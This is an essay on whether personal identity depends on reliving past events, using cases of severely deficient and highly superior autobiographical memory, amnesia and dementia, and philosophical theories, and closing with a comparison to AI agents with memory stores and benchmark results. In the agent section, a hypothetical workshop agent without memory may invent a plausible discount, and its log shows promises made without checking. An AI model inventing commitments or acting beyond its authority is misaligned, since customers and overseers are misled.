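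None of her 15 statements described a psychological trait. In the comparison group, such statements made up 51% of the total on average, and at least 25% for every woman. Of all the healthy adults who did Charlesworth's task, only about one in forty produced none. In the same thesis, healthy students gave more psychological statements if they had just recalled an event from their lives. Charlesworth takes the results as evidence that memories of events help people think of their traits.

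This conflicts less with the results from K.C. and D.B. than it may seem to, because they judged adjectives that someone else had supplied, while SA had to think of her own. When Charlesworth gave her statements and adjectives to rate, SA's answers were much like other people's. She may have known her traits even though they didn't come to mind within a minute.

Memory loss is also a doubtful explanation for the omission. SA's amnesia mainly covered the year of her illness and the years on either side, so she could still draw on decades of events to judge her character. She had also just lost her job as a teacher, which had been central to how she saw herself, and was surprised to hear herself say that she enjoyed gardening. When Charlesworth gave the task to a group of people with severe memory impairment, they produced fewer statements about themselves overall, but those with worse episodic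 memory did not produce fewer psychological statements. SA's result is worth following up, but it may reflect her circumstances more than her amnesia.

### Self-concept in dementia

Alzheimer's disease usually harms memory for recent events early on, while general knowledge holds up better. *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past* (Irish and Piguet, 2013) reports that people with semantic dementia, by contrast, gradually lose their knowledge of words and of the world but remember recent events relatively well. If the self-concept depended mainly on one kind of memory, one of these diseases should damage it much more than the other.

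People with Alzheimer's disease have trouble describing themselves. Rathbone and Moulin (2024), in *Understanding the relationship between self and memory through the IAM task*, discuss a 2004 study in which Donna Rose Addis and Lynette Tippett asked people to complete the sentence "I am" up to twenty times. Those with Alzheimer's disease gave vaguer answers than controls. Within that group, people who could name more acquaintances from early adulthood, or more events from childhood, also gave more answers. But the disease harms many abilities as it advances, including searching for words, so memory and self-description could decline together without one depending on the other.

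Most people with Alzheimer's disease can still rate how well adjectives describe them, though not always accurately. K.R., a woman with the disease, gave ratings that matched her family's view of her personality before the illness, but not what her daughter and a carer said about her current behaviour. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes this mismatch to her inability to learn new facts, including facts about herself, and contrasts her with K.C., whose semantic memory it calls "essentially uncompromised". That description overstates how intact K.C.'s semantic memory was, because K.C. learned new facts only with difficulty.

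Juskenaite and colleagues suspect that K.R. could no longer judge how her behaviour looked to others. They point to frontotemporal dementia, which changes personality and behaviour but often spares memory early on. People with it are usually unaware of dramatic changes in themselves, and in the early stages they judge their traits much less accurately than people with Alzheimer's disease, who remember less. An accurate self-concept evidently requires more than a good memory.

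The evidence from semantic dementia is less conclusive. In one study, people with the condition rated themselves much as healthy people did, but the researchers did not ask relatives to rate them, so nobody knows whether the ratings were accurate. *Preservation of Person-Specific Semantic Knowledge in Semantic Dementia* describes five people who recognised the names of people they knew personally better than the names of celebrities. Knowledge connected with one's own life may therefore last longer than other knowledge, which could help preserve the self-concept.

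### When families see a different person

Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked family members how much a relative with a brain disease still seemed like the same person. The relatives had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Families thought relatives with frontotemporal dementia had changed the most. Changes in moral character, such as a loss of honesty or compassion, best predicted how much a relative's identity seemed to have changed, while memory loss had no measurable effect.

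This counts against the common idea that people with dementia become someone else because they forget their lives. But the evidence consists of observers' judgements. A woman who says that her husband is a stranger to her may never doubt that he is the man she married. She is then probably talking about his character and their relationship, not about numerical identity. Her answers also don't show whether he feels continuous with his past. Moral changes may also especially trouble families because they have to live with someone who has become callous or dishonest.

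SDAM should pose little threat to identity by the standard these families used. McKinnon's memory has always been poor, as far as she knows, and nothing about it would make her husband think she had become a different person.

### Comparing amnesia with SDAM

Gao and colleagues examined K.C.'s brain after his death and estimated that he had lost 91% of the right hippocampus and 83% of the left. He also had damage in the frontal and occipital lobes and the thalamus, was slow to produce words and could not see part of what lay to his right. Any of these other problems might explain something he couldn't do, and his new calmness may have come from frontal damage rather than from memory loss.

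The extra damage matters less when interpreting what K.C. could still do. If he could judge his own traits with most of both hippocampi gone, an intact hippocampus can't be essential for that. Amnesia therefore provides better evidence about what people can do without episodic memory than about what its loss impairs.

The patients' dependence on relatives complicates even the evidence for their preserved abilities. D.B. lived with his daughter, and researchers judged his accuracy against her ratings. K.C.'s mother had a similar role, and over many years she could have taught him her view of his personality by repeating it. This is less plausible for D.B., who forgot new information within moments, unless he learned his daughter's view before his heart attack. The evidence also comes from very few people. K.C. was a main participant in more than 25 published studies, so a long list of papers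 on amnesia may include many about him.

H.C. is probably the closest comparison to people with SDAM. Halilova (2019) describes H.C. as having developmental amnesia, which results from brain damage early in life. Unlike K.C., H.C. therefore did not have thirty years of ordinary memory in which to form a self. H.C. was one of the three other people with amnesia who were as patient as controls when choosing between smaller and larger rewards, so a normal concern for future rewards developed in at least one person without normal episodic memory.

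## Arguments about whether selfhood depends on remembering

Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have argued about whether someone must remember an experience to be the person who had it. They have mostly relied on imaginary cases, such as memories copied from one brain into another. K.C. and D.B. were real people, but their brain damage impaired much more than memory. SDAM and HSAM occur in healthy people, so they are more useful for two arguments.

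### The two arguments

The argument from SDAM has four steps:

1. If selfhood requires re-experiencing past events, then anyone who cannot re-experience them lacks selfhood.
2. People with SDAM cannot re-experience past events.
3. People with SDAM do not lack selfhood.
4. So selfhood does not require re-experiencing past events.

If the first three steps are true, the conclusion must be true as well. The argument from HSAM is looser:

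1. If selfhood grows with episodic memory, then people with far more episodic memory than others have more selfhood.
2. People with HSAM have far more episodic memory than others.
3. Nothing shows that they have more selfhood.
4. So selfhood probably does not grow with episodic memory.

Step 3 is based only on a lack of evidence, and hardly anyone has looked for any. Someone who thinks selfhood depends on memory could also reply that selfhood grows with memory only up to a point. Vitamin C prevents scurvy, but ten times the necessary amount doesn't make anyone ten times healthier. If ordinary memory is already enough, the extra memory of people with HSAM would add nothing to their selfhood, but selfhood would still depend on memory. So the HSAM argument counts only against the idea that selfhood keeps increasing as memory does.

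### Whether the two groups differ in reliving

Step 2 of the SDAM argument depends on people's reports about their own minds, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distrusts. He argues that people who say they have no mental imagery are probably mistaken. If imagery varied as much as people claim, those with and without it should perform very differently on tasks that seem to need it, and he finds no evidence that they do. A sceptic could say the same about people who report that they never relive anything.

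Brons (2019), in *Aphantasia, SDAM, and Episodic Memory*, one of the few philosophical papers to discuss SDAM by name, replies to Schwitzgebel that people can be wrong about any detail of their experience without being wrong about all of it, and that someone without images may solve the same task by other means. Schwitzgebel also trusts his own introspection when he describes his vivid imagery, so he can't easily dismiss the introspection of people who find none. This is a good reply about whether a person has images at all, but it is weaker about reliving, which may be faint and which people have to compare with other people's descriptions of theirs. The missing recollection signals in the three original SDAM cases support step 2 better, though only for those three people.

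Brons also argues that episodic memory consists of separable abilities. People with SDAM do not re-experience past events, but they still have memories they take to be of their own past, and some carry emotion. Marco Giancotti's feelings about his grandfather fit this description. Brons thinks that aphantasia probably causes SDAM and writes that all three people in the original SDAM cases have aphantasia, although Conti and colleagues later noted that nobody had formally tested their imagery.

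Other philosophers disagree about what counts as episodic memory. *Aphantasia and Imageless Episodic Memory* (2026) describes a standard view that a mental image is an essential part of episodic memory. De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, disputes Tulving's requirement that a person be aware of reliving the event. If De Brigard is right, someone with SDAM who can report what happened at a particular lunch may have an episodic memory of it. The SDAM argument is therefore safer as an argument about re-experiencing than about episodic memory as a whole.

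Step 2 of the HSAM argument has the opposite problem. People with HSAM recall far more dated events than others, but those in the 2018 scanning study did not rate their reliving as any stronger than others did. So the argument can be used to test whether selfhood grows with the number of events a person recalls, but not yet whether it grows with how intensely they relive each one.

### Four kinds of selfhood

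Whether step 3 is true in either argument depends on which kind of selfhood is in question:

| | Do people with SDAM have it? | Do people with HSAM have more of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical identity | Yes on most theories, no on a strict memory theory | On most theories it has no degrees |
| Felt continuity | Probably, but their accounts are mixed | Unknown |
| Self-concept | Yes | They predict their own feelings no better than others |
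| Narrative identity | Yes, with few or no remembered scenes | No sign of it |

Susie McKinnon, her husband and her employer all regard her as the same person she was last year, based on her body, her character and the records of her life. Someone who believes that identity consists in memory will say that these are only the usual signs of identity, and no memory test can disprove that view.

The arguments that selfhood does not depend on remembering are strongest for self-concept. McKinnon could describe herself readily, and K.C. and D.B. judged their own traits fairly well without any episodic memory. The arguments are also fairly strong for narrative identity. In *Do episodic & semantic autobiographical memory contribute to self-continuity?*, Davis compared three men with amnesia, aged 54 to 68, with 19 healthy men, using one interview about their life stories and another about persisting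 over time. Narrative identity was preserved in the men with amnesia, though three people are too few to show that it always is.

Felt continuity is the hardest to judge. McKinnon and Giancotti describe feeling very distant from their pasts but don't doubt that those pasts are their own. Wantzen and Witt's questionnaire on aphantasia didn't measure how continuous people feel. Memory disorders provide more evidence. Davis, Tippett and Addis (2026) reviewed it, along with 153 publications on felt continuity, in *Towards a comprehensive understanding of the processes underlying phenomenological continuity*. In some studies, people with Alzheimer's disease or damage to the hippocampus were just as likely as healthy people to say that they were fundamentally the same person as before. In others, memory loss was associated with a weaker sense of continuity. The extreme case is H.M., who could not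 form new episodic memories after brain surgery and seemed stuck in the present.

Davis and colleagues suggest that besides episodic memory, a person can feel continuous because of bodily sensations and habits, a life that follows its expected course, and nostalgia, which may bring back what it was like to be one's younger self without recalling any particular event. A person could therefore lose one of these sources and still feel continuous. This explanation would fit McKinnon well, since she has lived in the same body and been married to the same man for decades. But much of the evidence is indirect. The review found no study that directly tested whether people who sense their bodies poorly also feel less continuous.

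It is still unknown whether people with HSAM feel more continuous over time than others do, because the only hint is the questionnaire item about experiencing things as one did in childhood.

### Locke's memory criterion

John Locke held that a person's identity extends as far back as their consciousness of past actions and thoughts can reach. Schechtman (2024), in *Personal identity and mental time travel*, points out that Locke wrote of sameness of consciousness and never quite said that memory constitutes identity. But many readers take him to mean memory from the inside, with imagery, feeling and a sense of reliving. This view appeals mostly for practical reasons. Locke called "person" a "forensic" term, meaning that it concerns whom to praise or blame and whose future someone has reason to care about. It seems unfair to punish somebody for an act they cannot be conscious of having done.

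On a strict memory reading, Martin is not the person who got married, and if he can't relive borrowing a neighbour's ladder last week, he is not the person who borrowed it either. Locke could accept this, because he distinguished the same man, a living human body, from the same person. He wouldn't have to give up his view in response to the SDAM argument, since its third step assumes that Martin is a lasting person. But the argument does make his view harder to accept. Martin returns the ladder, keeps his promises and expects people to hold him to them, so a theory meant to explain responsibility would imply that his neighbours should stop holding him responsible, even though that practice works.

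Ordinary forgetting raises this problem on a smaller scale. Most people cannot relive any part of a typical Tuesday in 2006. Even people with HSAM have no memory of some days, though they presumably existed on those days.

The usual revision of Locke's theory connects distant times through a chain of overlapping memories. Thomas Reid, an early critic of Locke, imagined an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy. The young officer still remembered the flogging, so if overlapping memories are enough, the general and the boy are the same person. This revision deals with ordinary forgetting but not with SDAM, because Martin has no relived memories to serve as links. If only relived memories count, it follows that he has never been the same person from one day to the next.

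### Counting Parfit's connections

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit counted memories as direct psychological connections, along with carrying out an earlier intention and keeping a belief, a desire or a trait of character. On his account, a person today is strongly connected to someone yesterday if they share at least half as many direct connections as hold from day to day in nearly every actual life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of these strong connections.

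Here is how the count might go for Martin between a Monday and a Tuesday. All the numbers are invented, and the left column gives the usual minimum from one day to the next.

| Connections from Monday to Tuesday | Usual minimum | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Relived memories | 150 | 0 |
| Remembered facts about his own life | 150 | 140 |
| Other beliefs | 350 | 350 |
| Desires and values | 100 | 100 |
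| Traits, skills and habits | 200 | 200 |
| Intentions | 50 | 45 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **835** |
| **Total without either kind of memory** | **700** | **695** |

Martin needs 500 connections, half the usual minimum, and has 835. If a stricter critic excludes all memories, he needs 350 and has 695. He fails only if just relived memories count, because he would then need 75 and has none.

The result depends on counting all connections equally, which someone sympathetic to Locke might refuse to do. Suppose each relived memory counts as much as ten other connections. The usual minimum becomes 2,350, the requirement rises to 1,175, and Martin's 835 is no longer enough. With these numbers, he falls short once a relived memory counts for more than about five and a half ordinary connections. Parfit's theory can therefore accommodate SDAM only if relived memories don't count for much more than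 other connections, and SDAM alone can't show how much they should count. It is also unclear how to count beliefs, since knowing the way to work might be one belief or fifty.

Parfit thought that these connections, which come in degrees, are what matters in survival, not identity. Ruth can relive returning her boots in March 2006, so she has more direct connections to that day than she would with an ordinary memory. A follower of Parfit could therefore reject step 3 of the HSAM argument and say that Ruth does have more of what matters. But this conclusion follows from how Parfit counts connections, and it doesn't show that Ruth feels closer to her past or has more reason than Martin to keep an old promise.

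### R.B., whose memories did not feel like his own

Schechtman objects that psychological continuity, as Parfit and others define it, leaves out the rich experience of one's own past that made identity seem important. One unusual patient apparently relived events without this experience, which suggests that reliving alone does not supply it.

R.B., a forty-three-year-old electronic design engineer, injured his head in 2002 when a car hit him while he was riding his bicycle. Klein and Nichols (2012) report in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* that he could still recall events from before the accident at will, and that other people confirmed these events had happened. But he felt that he did not "own" the memories. Recalling a childhood day on the beach with his family was like looking at a photograph of "someone else's vacation". He could re-run the experience of studying with friends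 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but it felt like something his parents had described from their own college days. He did feel ownership of the fact that he had a degree from MIT.

Without the feeling that his memories were his own, R.B. was not sad about having to learn to walk again, because it seemed to him that he was learning for the first time. The feeling later returned to one memory at a time, in no order he could make out. After about eight months, all the memories felt like his.

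Klein and Nichols conclude that one process supplies the content of a memory and another marks it as one's own. They take this to refute Reid, who thought that nobody could remember an event without the conviction that they had existed at the time. Reid could reply that R.B. had this conviction and lacked only the feeling that the memories were his, since R.B. said that intellectually he never doubted that the events were part of his life.

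The case rests on one man's account of his own mind after a head injury that also affected his attention and language. Other people could confirm that he had been to the beach, but not that he was recollecting it rather than vividly imagining it from what he knew. If his account is right, re-experiencing is not enough for felt continuity. This complements the SDAM argument, which concerns whether it is necessary.

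Klein and Nichols nevertheless say that episodic memory seems essential to the sense of being the same person over time. They rely on D.B., who was "unaware that he had a past". McKinnon is a problem for this claim because she is well aware that she has a past. D.B. had also forgotten many facts about his life, which may partly explain his unawareness. McKinnon's case suggests that a person can know she has a past from such facts alone.

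Klein and Nichols allow in a footnote that knowledge of one's own traits might also give a person a sense of continuing, which gives them an answer to the SDAM argument. Klein (2013) opens with a similar idea from 1698, when the Earl of Shaftesbury wrote of his outlook and character, "If I carry that with me 'tis I". By this standard, McKinnon could recognise herself in the past by what she was like, although she would need to learn this from other people or records.

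R.B.'s case is also relevant to the dispute over whether memory theories of identity are circular. Someone who sincerely claims to remember leading the Normans at Hastings is deluded, because he isn't William the Conqueror. A theory that defines identity by genuine memory therefore seems to presuppose the identity it is meant to define. Parfit used the notion of quasi-memory to avoid this circularity. A person has an accurate quasi-memory if they seem to remember an experience, *someone* had that experience, and it caused the apparent memory in the right way.

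Schechtman argued in 1990 that removing the owner from a memory doesn't work, because what remains is either a delusion or a memory that still presupposes whose it was. Klein and Nichols reply that R.B. had accurate memories without feeling that they were his. This gives Parfit some support, but the memories were all R.B.'s own, so the case doesn't show that anyone could have somebody else's.

### Conway's self-memory system

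The psychologist Martin Conway was more concerned with how memory and the self affect each other than with what makes someone the same person. In his theory, a "working self", made up of a person's current goals and beliefs about themselves, influences what they store and can later recall. This explains why someone might remember a job interview for decades but forget what they had for lunch that day. Knowledge of a life has levels, from long periods ("when I worked in insurance") through general events ("the Monday meetings") to the sights and sounds of one occasion. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* says that in accounts of this kind, remembering serves the continuity of identity as much as accuracy.

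The theory can also accept the SDAM argument without much difficulty. People with SDAM keep the upper levels, and DR relies on them when she searches for an event. Conway moved in this direction too. *Autobiographical memory and amnesia* (Rathbone, 2009), which he co-wrote, rejects the Lockean idea that the self depends entirely on memory of this kind, and argues that conceptual knowledge can ground the self in amnesia. The SDAM argument weakens only a stricter version of the theory, in which a person's general knowledge of their life must stay attached to episodes they can relive. *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* reports Conway's view that the structures of autobiographical memory "typically" include at least one episodic memory, which allows for exceptions.

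HSAM is harder for Conway to explain. According to the same review, he held that episodic memories, which often cover only minutes or hours, last only if they become part of these larger structures. Jill Price's spaghetti dinner in 1993 doesn't seem to have been part of any plan or turning point. Conway could answer that the calendar is a structure for Price, and that holding on to the past had been one of her goals since she left her childhood home. That may be true of her. But if any remembered day counts as important to the self just because someone remembered it, the theory no longer predicts what people will forget.

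### Schechtman's narrative view

Schechtman (2026), in *Defending the narrative self*, argues that people become mature selves by learning to narrate their lives. Most of this narration is implicit. An adult usually knows, without thinking about it, roughly how far through life they are and whether finding a partner or building a career is probably ahead of or behind them. Schechtman doesn't mean that everyone composes an autobiography, or that whatever story a person tells about themselves is true.

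Her account of how this begins draws on the psychologist Robyn Fivush. For example, a small child says "strawberries", and a parent reminds the child that they bought some at the shop, that the child refused to share them with a brother, who was sad, and that the child then apologised. The parent may also ask about strawberries for a birthday cake. Through many such conversations, children learn to connect events with feelings, consequences and plans, and come to see themselves as people with a past and a future.

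Schechtman could reply to the SDAM argument that implicit narration doesn't require reliving the past. She notes that people with Alzheimer's disease can keep the sense of leading a human life for a time after losing much of the memory that gave rise to it. People with severe memory loss are often distressed that they can't place their experiences, which suggests to her that they still regard their lives as theirs to follow.

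SDAM is a harder test than either of these because people who have it have never, as far as they know, been able to relive events. Fivush thinks that shared reminiscing teaches children to be aware of themselves as the one who had the experience. McKinnon took part in family storytelling but assumed that everyone was repeating and embellishing what they had heard. She seems to have learned to tell such stories without gaining that awareness. This supports Schechtman's claim that narration makes the self, but it weakens the link between narration and re-experiencing that Schechtman takes from Fivush.

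In her 2024 paper, Schechtman gives reliving a larger role. She proposes that people "borrow affect" from their past and future selves when they remember or imagine, and that this produces a strong experience of lasting through time. McKinnon apparently can't borrow affect this way, since thinking about the attack on her husband doesn't bring back her fear. On this view, she would lack one contribution to personal identity, though Schechtman calls it only one piece of a fuller account. Rebecca Sharrock's childhood feelings return at full strength and leave her confused, so borrowing a great deal of affect may not help either.

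The HSAM argument fits the narrative view well. Schechtman quotes the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who wrote in 1932 that in a changing world "literal recall is extraordinarily unimportant". *Memory Modification and Authenticity* similarly argues that people must summarise and select to give a meaningful account of a life. Adding irrelevant details would not improve the account, and would spoil it only if they crowded out the rest. Price's constant stream of memories might do that, although a detail such as Ruth's boots would not.

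### Strawson's Episodic people

Galen Strawson thinks that philosophers like Schechtman have generalised from their own experience. According to Mackenzie and Jacqueline Poltera (2010), he rejects both the claim that people typically experience their lives as a story and the claim that doing so is essential to living well. Strawson (2004) insists in *Against Narrativity* that "there are deeply non-Narrative people" and that they can have good lives.

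Strawson divides people into two types. Diachronic people feel that their present self was there in the past and will be there in the future. Episodic people do not, and he counts himself among them. The name can be confusing, because being Episodic has nothing to do with lacking episodic memory. Strawson can remember some of his experiences from the inside and knows that they happened to the human being he is, but he doesn't feel that his present self was there.

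Two invented people show the difference. Anna can relive her twentieth birthday in detail but feels that it happened to an earlier self, so she is Episodic with good episodic memory. Martin can't relive any of his birthdays but takes it for granted that he was there for all of them, so he is Diachronic without episodic memory. For some months, R.B. felt as Anna does about everything before his accident. Giancotti's past feels to him like a stranger's, so he may be Episodic as well as having SDAM, but McKinnon feels that she has always been the woman she is now.

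Strawson could accept the conclusions of both arguments, since he doesn't think a person needs to feel extended through time. But SDAM supports his view less than it might seem to, because people with SDAM are not necessarily non-Narrative. Giancotti and Sadie Dingfelder both arrange the facts of their lives into stories.

The evidence is more useful against one of his critics. *Spectator to One's Own Life* argues that a life without a sense of extending through time would probably be fragmented and certainly lack integrity. McKinnon has stayed married for decades and has firm opinions, so integrity apparently doesn't require reliving one's commitments. It may still require feeling that one made them. To test that, researchers would have to find people who are clearly Episodic and ask their friends how reliable they are.

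### The view that a person is an organism

On the biological view, each of us is a living human organism, and we last as long as the organism stays alive, whatever happens to our memories. Eric Olson defended this view in *The Human Animal* (1997), arguing that each of us was once a fetus with no mental life and could survive in a permanent coma. Another argument for the view is that wherever there is a person, there is also an animal with the same brain. If the animal thinks and the person is something else, then two beings are having every thought, when there seems to be only one thinker.

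Olson would accept the conclusion of the SDAM argument for numerical identity, since Martin and the bridegroom are the same animal. He would also accept the conclusion of the HSAM argument, because an organism can't become more itself by remembering more. But SDAM is not evidence that he is right, because Parfit's broader count of connections also makes Martin the same person from day to day. The two theories disagree about cases such as a surgeon moving someone's brain into another body, where many people feel that the person would go with the brain.

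### Claims the cases refute, weaken or leave untouched

If the case reports are even roughly accurate, some adults can know their own character without reliving past events, as McKinnon does. Some can also put their lives in order without remembered scenes, as Giancotti does, if he has SDAM.

The cases weaken but do not refute the claim that a child must relive events to *develop* a self. Nobody can now check whether McKinnon could relive events at the age of six, and early amnesia like H.C.'s usually comes with brain damage. For stronger evidence, researchers would have to test the memories of many young children and follow them into adulthood, hoping that a few had SDAM. The cases also weaken the claim that people know themselves better the more events they can recall, though the HSAM evidence is mostly about predicting and remembering feelings.

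Neither condition can show that selfhood needs no memory at all. People with SDAM remember words, faces, skills and many facts about themselves. They may also keep traces of events that they can't recall. The philosopher Mark Rowlands calls such traces "Rilkean" memories, after the poet Rilke. Michaelian (2018), in a *Book Review* of Rowlands's work, explains a Rilkean memory as an act of remembering that persists in another form after its content is lost, and that helps to sustain the self. McKinnon's cruises might survive in this way as a liking for warm places. This would be hard to disprove, since almost any taste or habit could come from something forgotten.

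A patient whom Störring described in 1936 may come closest to having a self without memory. Klein and Nichols report that his thoughts and perceptions faded after about a second, yet he seemed to feel like a continuous person in each moment. He must still have retained some of what had just happened, because otherwise he could not have finished a word.

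## What the human cases suggest about AI agents with memory

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching files or sending emails, to carry out a task over many steps. Developers increasingly give agents records of their past work, and some explain this in terms of selfhood. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, introduces memory by stating that it "enables us to have an identity" and that severe memory loss "leads to loss of identity". This claim is too simple even for people, since K.C. and D.B. could judge their own characters without remembering past events. Researchers can test related claims more cleanly in agents, because they can run the same agent with and without its records.

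### How agents carry information forward

A model's weights are the numbers that developers adjust during training. They hold its general knowledge, skills and habits of response, and they usually stay the same while an agent works. The working context is the text the model can read at one moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its searches. According to *Using agent memory*, in the documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, each session of the company's managed agents starts with a fresh context by default, so the agent loses whatever it built up in the last session.

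To keep anything else, the agent or the software around it has to write it down. One method is compaction, which replaces older text with a summary when a long conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read. Another is to keep files or logs that the agent can open or search later. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory that persists between sessions, in which Claude can create, read, change and delete files. Claude automatically receives an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else, because its context "might be reset at any moment".

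*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) sorts memory methods into five families: compressing the context, retrieving from a store, reflecting on past attempts, moving text between levels of storage, and training the agent to manage its own memory. Some systems also reorganise records between sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and preferences, and rewrites the stored memories. Dreaming can also combine lessons from several agents.

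Engineers borrow words such as "episodic" and "dreaming" from psychology, but a file labelled "episodic memory" need not work like human episodic memory. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, uses the human terms only as "conceptual motivation" and classifies systems by how they store and use information.

### One agent with three kinds of memory

Suppose a furniture workshop uses an agent to write to its customers. On 4 March the agent promised Leila, who owns a café, 10% off her next order of chairs. On 21 March, after the price of oak rose, they agreed on 5% and free delivery instead. In June the manager asks the agent what it promised Leila in March and what sort of agent it is. Its answers might go like this:

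| What the agent has | The promise to Leila | What sort of agent it is |
|---|---|---|
| No store | It doesn't know, though it might invent a plausible discount | Polite, and careful about what it promises |
| Summarised facts | 5% off and free delivery | Polite and careful, and it handles the café accounts |
| Full dated log | 10% on 4 March, replaced on 21 March by 5% and free delivery because oak cost more | Polite, but it made five of its fourteen delivery promises without checking with the workshop |

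The answer about Leila depends entirely on the store. The answer about character hardly changes between the first two rows because it comes mostly from the weights and from the workshop's written instructions, which the agent reads at the start of every session. The log provides evidence against which the agent's description of its own character can be checked. Without it, the agent's view of itself could be out of date, as it was for K.R., the woman with Alzheimer's disease.

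The log also allows an error that the summary avoids, because a search for Leila's discount might find the message of 4 March and miss the later one.

### Where the comparison with SDAM fits and fails

The agent with summarised facts is somewhat like Susie McKinnon. She knows about her nephew's wedding only as a fact, and the agent has a line about a discount but no record of the conversation it came from. Both can still say what they are like. The agent with no memory store is closer to K.C., because it keeps what it learned in training but can't add to it.

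The comparison does not extend to re-experiencing. McKinnon lacks the ability most people have to relive past events, but there is no evidence that any agent relives anything, however detailed its records. Giving the workshop's agent a full log would therefore be more like giving Martin a very good diary than an ordinary memory. Asking the agent whether it relives events wouldn't settle the matter, because models learn from a great deal of human writing about what remembering is like and could describe it convincingly whether or not they experienced it.

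Whether AI agents can have episodic memory depends on the definition. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, acknowledges that Tulving's definition, "mental time travel", seems to exclude them. But some researchers require only a combined record of what happened, where and when. Scrub jays may meet that standard, since they behave as if they remember which food they hid, where and how long ago. An agent with a dated log would meet it too. DeChant calls this a functional equivalent of episodic memory, a reasonable term as long as nobody takes it as evidence that agents relive events.

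### Where the comparison with HSAM fits and fails

The agent with a dated log looks more like Ruth. Given a date, either can often report what happened, including trivial details. Both may also be prone to cue overload, since searching for "discount" doesn't help much when the log contains thousands of discounts.

An AI agent's log keeps the exact words, while people with HSAM have gaps and form false memories as other people do. When an agent with a log goes wrong, it is usually because someone recorded the wrong thing, the search missed the right record, or the agent found the record and didn't use it. Unlike Jill Price's unwanted memories, a log has no effect until a program or an agent opens it.

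A more basic difference is that other people can change or copy an agent's memories. Developers can edit, export and delete the memories in Anthropic's stores, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that several agents can use the same store at once. If the workshop gave Leila's log to a second agent, that agent could report the promise as exactly as the agent that made it. Parfit had to imagine quasi-memories of somebody else's experiences, but an agent can easily have accurate records of another agent's work.

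Many agents can also run on the same weights at the same time, each with its own memory store. "The same agent" could then mean the same weights, the same store or the same unbroken session. Studies of SDAM and HSAM offer little help in choosing among these, because they concern how much one person remembers, and every person studied had a single brain and a single past.

### Whether memory helps agents finish their work

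Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested a case much like Leila's discount. In one session, a simulated customer agreed on a refund but told the agent not to pay it yet. In a later session, the agent had to pay the right amount. The researchers had checked that this amount did not appear in the later session. Other tasks involved computer systems and personal appointments. In the first round of experiments, agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on a fact from an earlier session, but 83% to 100% of the tasks that didn't. They could do the work when everything they needed was in front of them, as K.C. could with the choices that researchers set out for him.

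In the hardest version, the customer changed the agreed fact before the final session. Three models (GPT-4.1, a smaller version of it and Claude Haiku 4.5) produced these results across the three kinds of work:

| What the agent could use | Tasks completed after the fact had changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 0–5% |
| Complete transcripts | 100% |
| A search for similar records | 30–95% |
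| A summary rewritten after each session | 80–100% |
| A list of facts that overwrote old values | 70–100% |

Searches often returned the old and new values together without marking which was current. In the first round, searches returned the latest value 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times. The ranges are wide partly because each combination involved only ten short series of sessions, but a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same weakness with searches on customer support.

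These experiments support the idea that an agent needs some record of its commitments, but they don't show that it needs a detailed history. A summary did nearly as well as complete transcripts, which made each session considerably more expensive. On questions about long conversations, *AI YOU Town* (2026) found that removing all memory cut GPT-5.4's average score from 0.628 to 0.417. Removing only one kind of memory mattered much less. Qwen-3.6-Max scored 0.641 with all its memory, 0.618 without its summaries of events and 0.631 without its store of general facts. Each store could evidently make up for most of what the other lacked, much as people with SDAM often manage by relying on facts.

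*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) replaced the transcript of a task in progress with the last two exchanges and whatever a search returned, and the success rate fell from 38% to zero. So even if an agent can manage without the details of last month's sessions, it may still need a continuous record of its current task.

Memory also doesn't guarantee that an agent completes its task. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best of three memory systems raised average progress from 0.238 to 0.316, but agents still rarely completed a whole task. In *From Language to Action* (2026), adding records of up to three earlier attempts had no consistent effect on whether robot agents succeeded. Anthropic reports a much larger benefit at the legal AI company Harvey, where completion rates rose about sixfold in tests with dreaming. Anthropic doesn't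 give the starting rate or describe the comparison, so this figure deserves less weight.

### Old mistakes and outdated records

People with HSAM are not reliably better at predicting their feelings or having creative ideas, so storing everything might not make an agent wiser either. Experiments with agents support this.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned routes for a car over the next few seconds, and one identified attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent looked up the most similar past tasks and used them as examples. The researchers varied which of its own attempts it could keep:

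| Records the agent kept | Hospital questions | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus records that later proved unhelpful | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

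Two of the agents did clearly worse when they kept everything than when they learned nothing new. The more a new task resembled an old one, the more closely the agent copied its old output, including any mistakes. It then stored the repeated mistakes as further examples.

Selective deletion helped when the researchers could judge the records reliably with an answer key, which a working agent would seldom have. When a language model judged the records instead, deleting those that seemed unhelpful lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, though the researchers saw the same copying in two stronger models.

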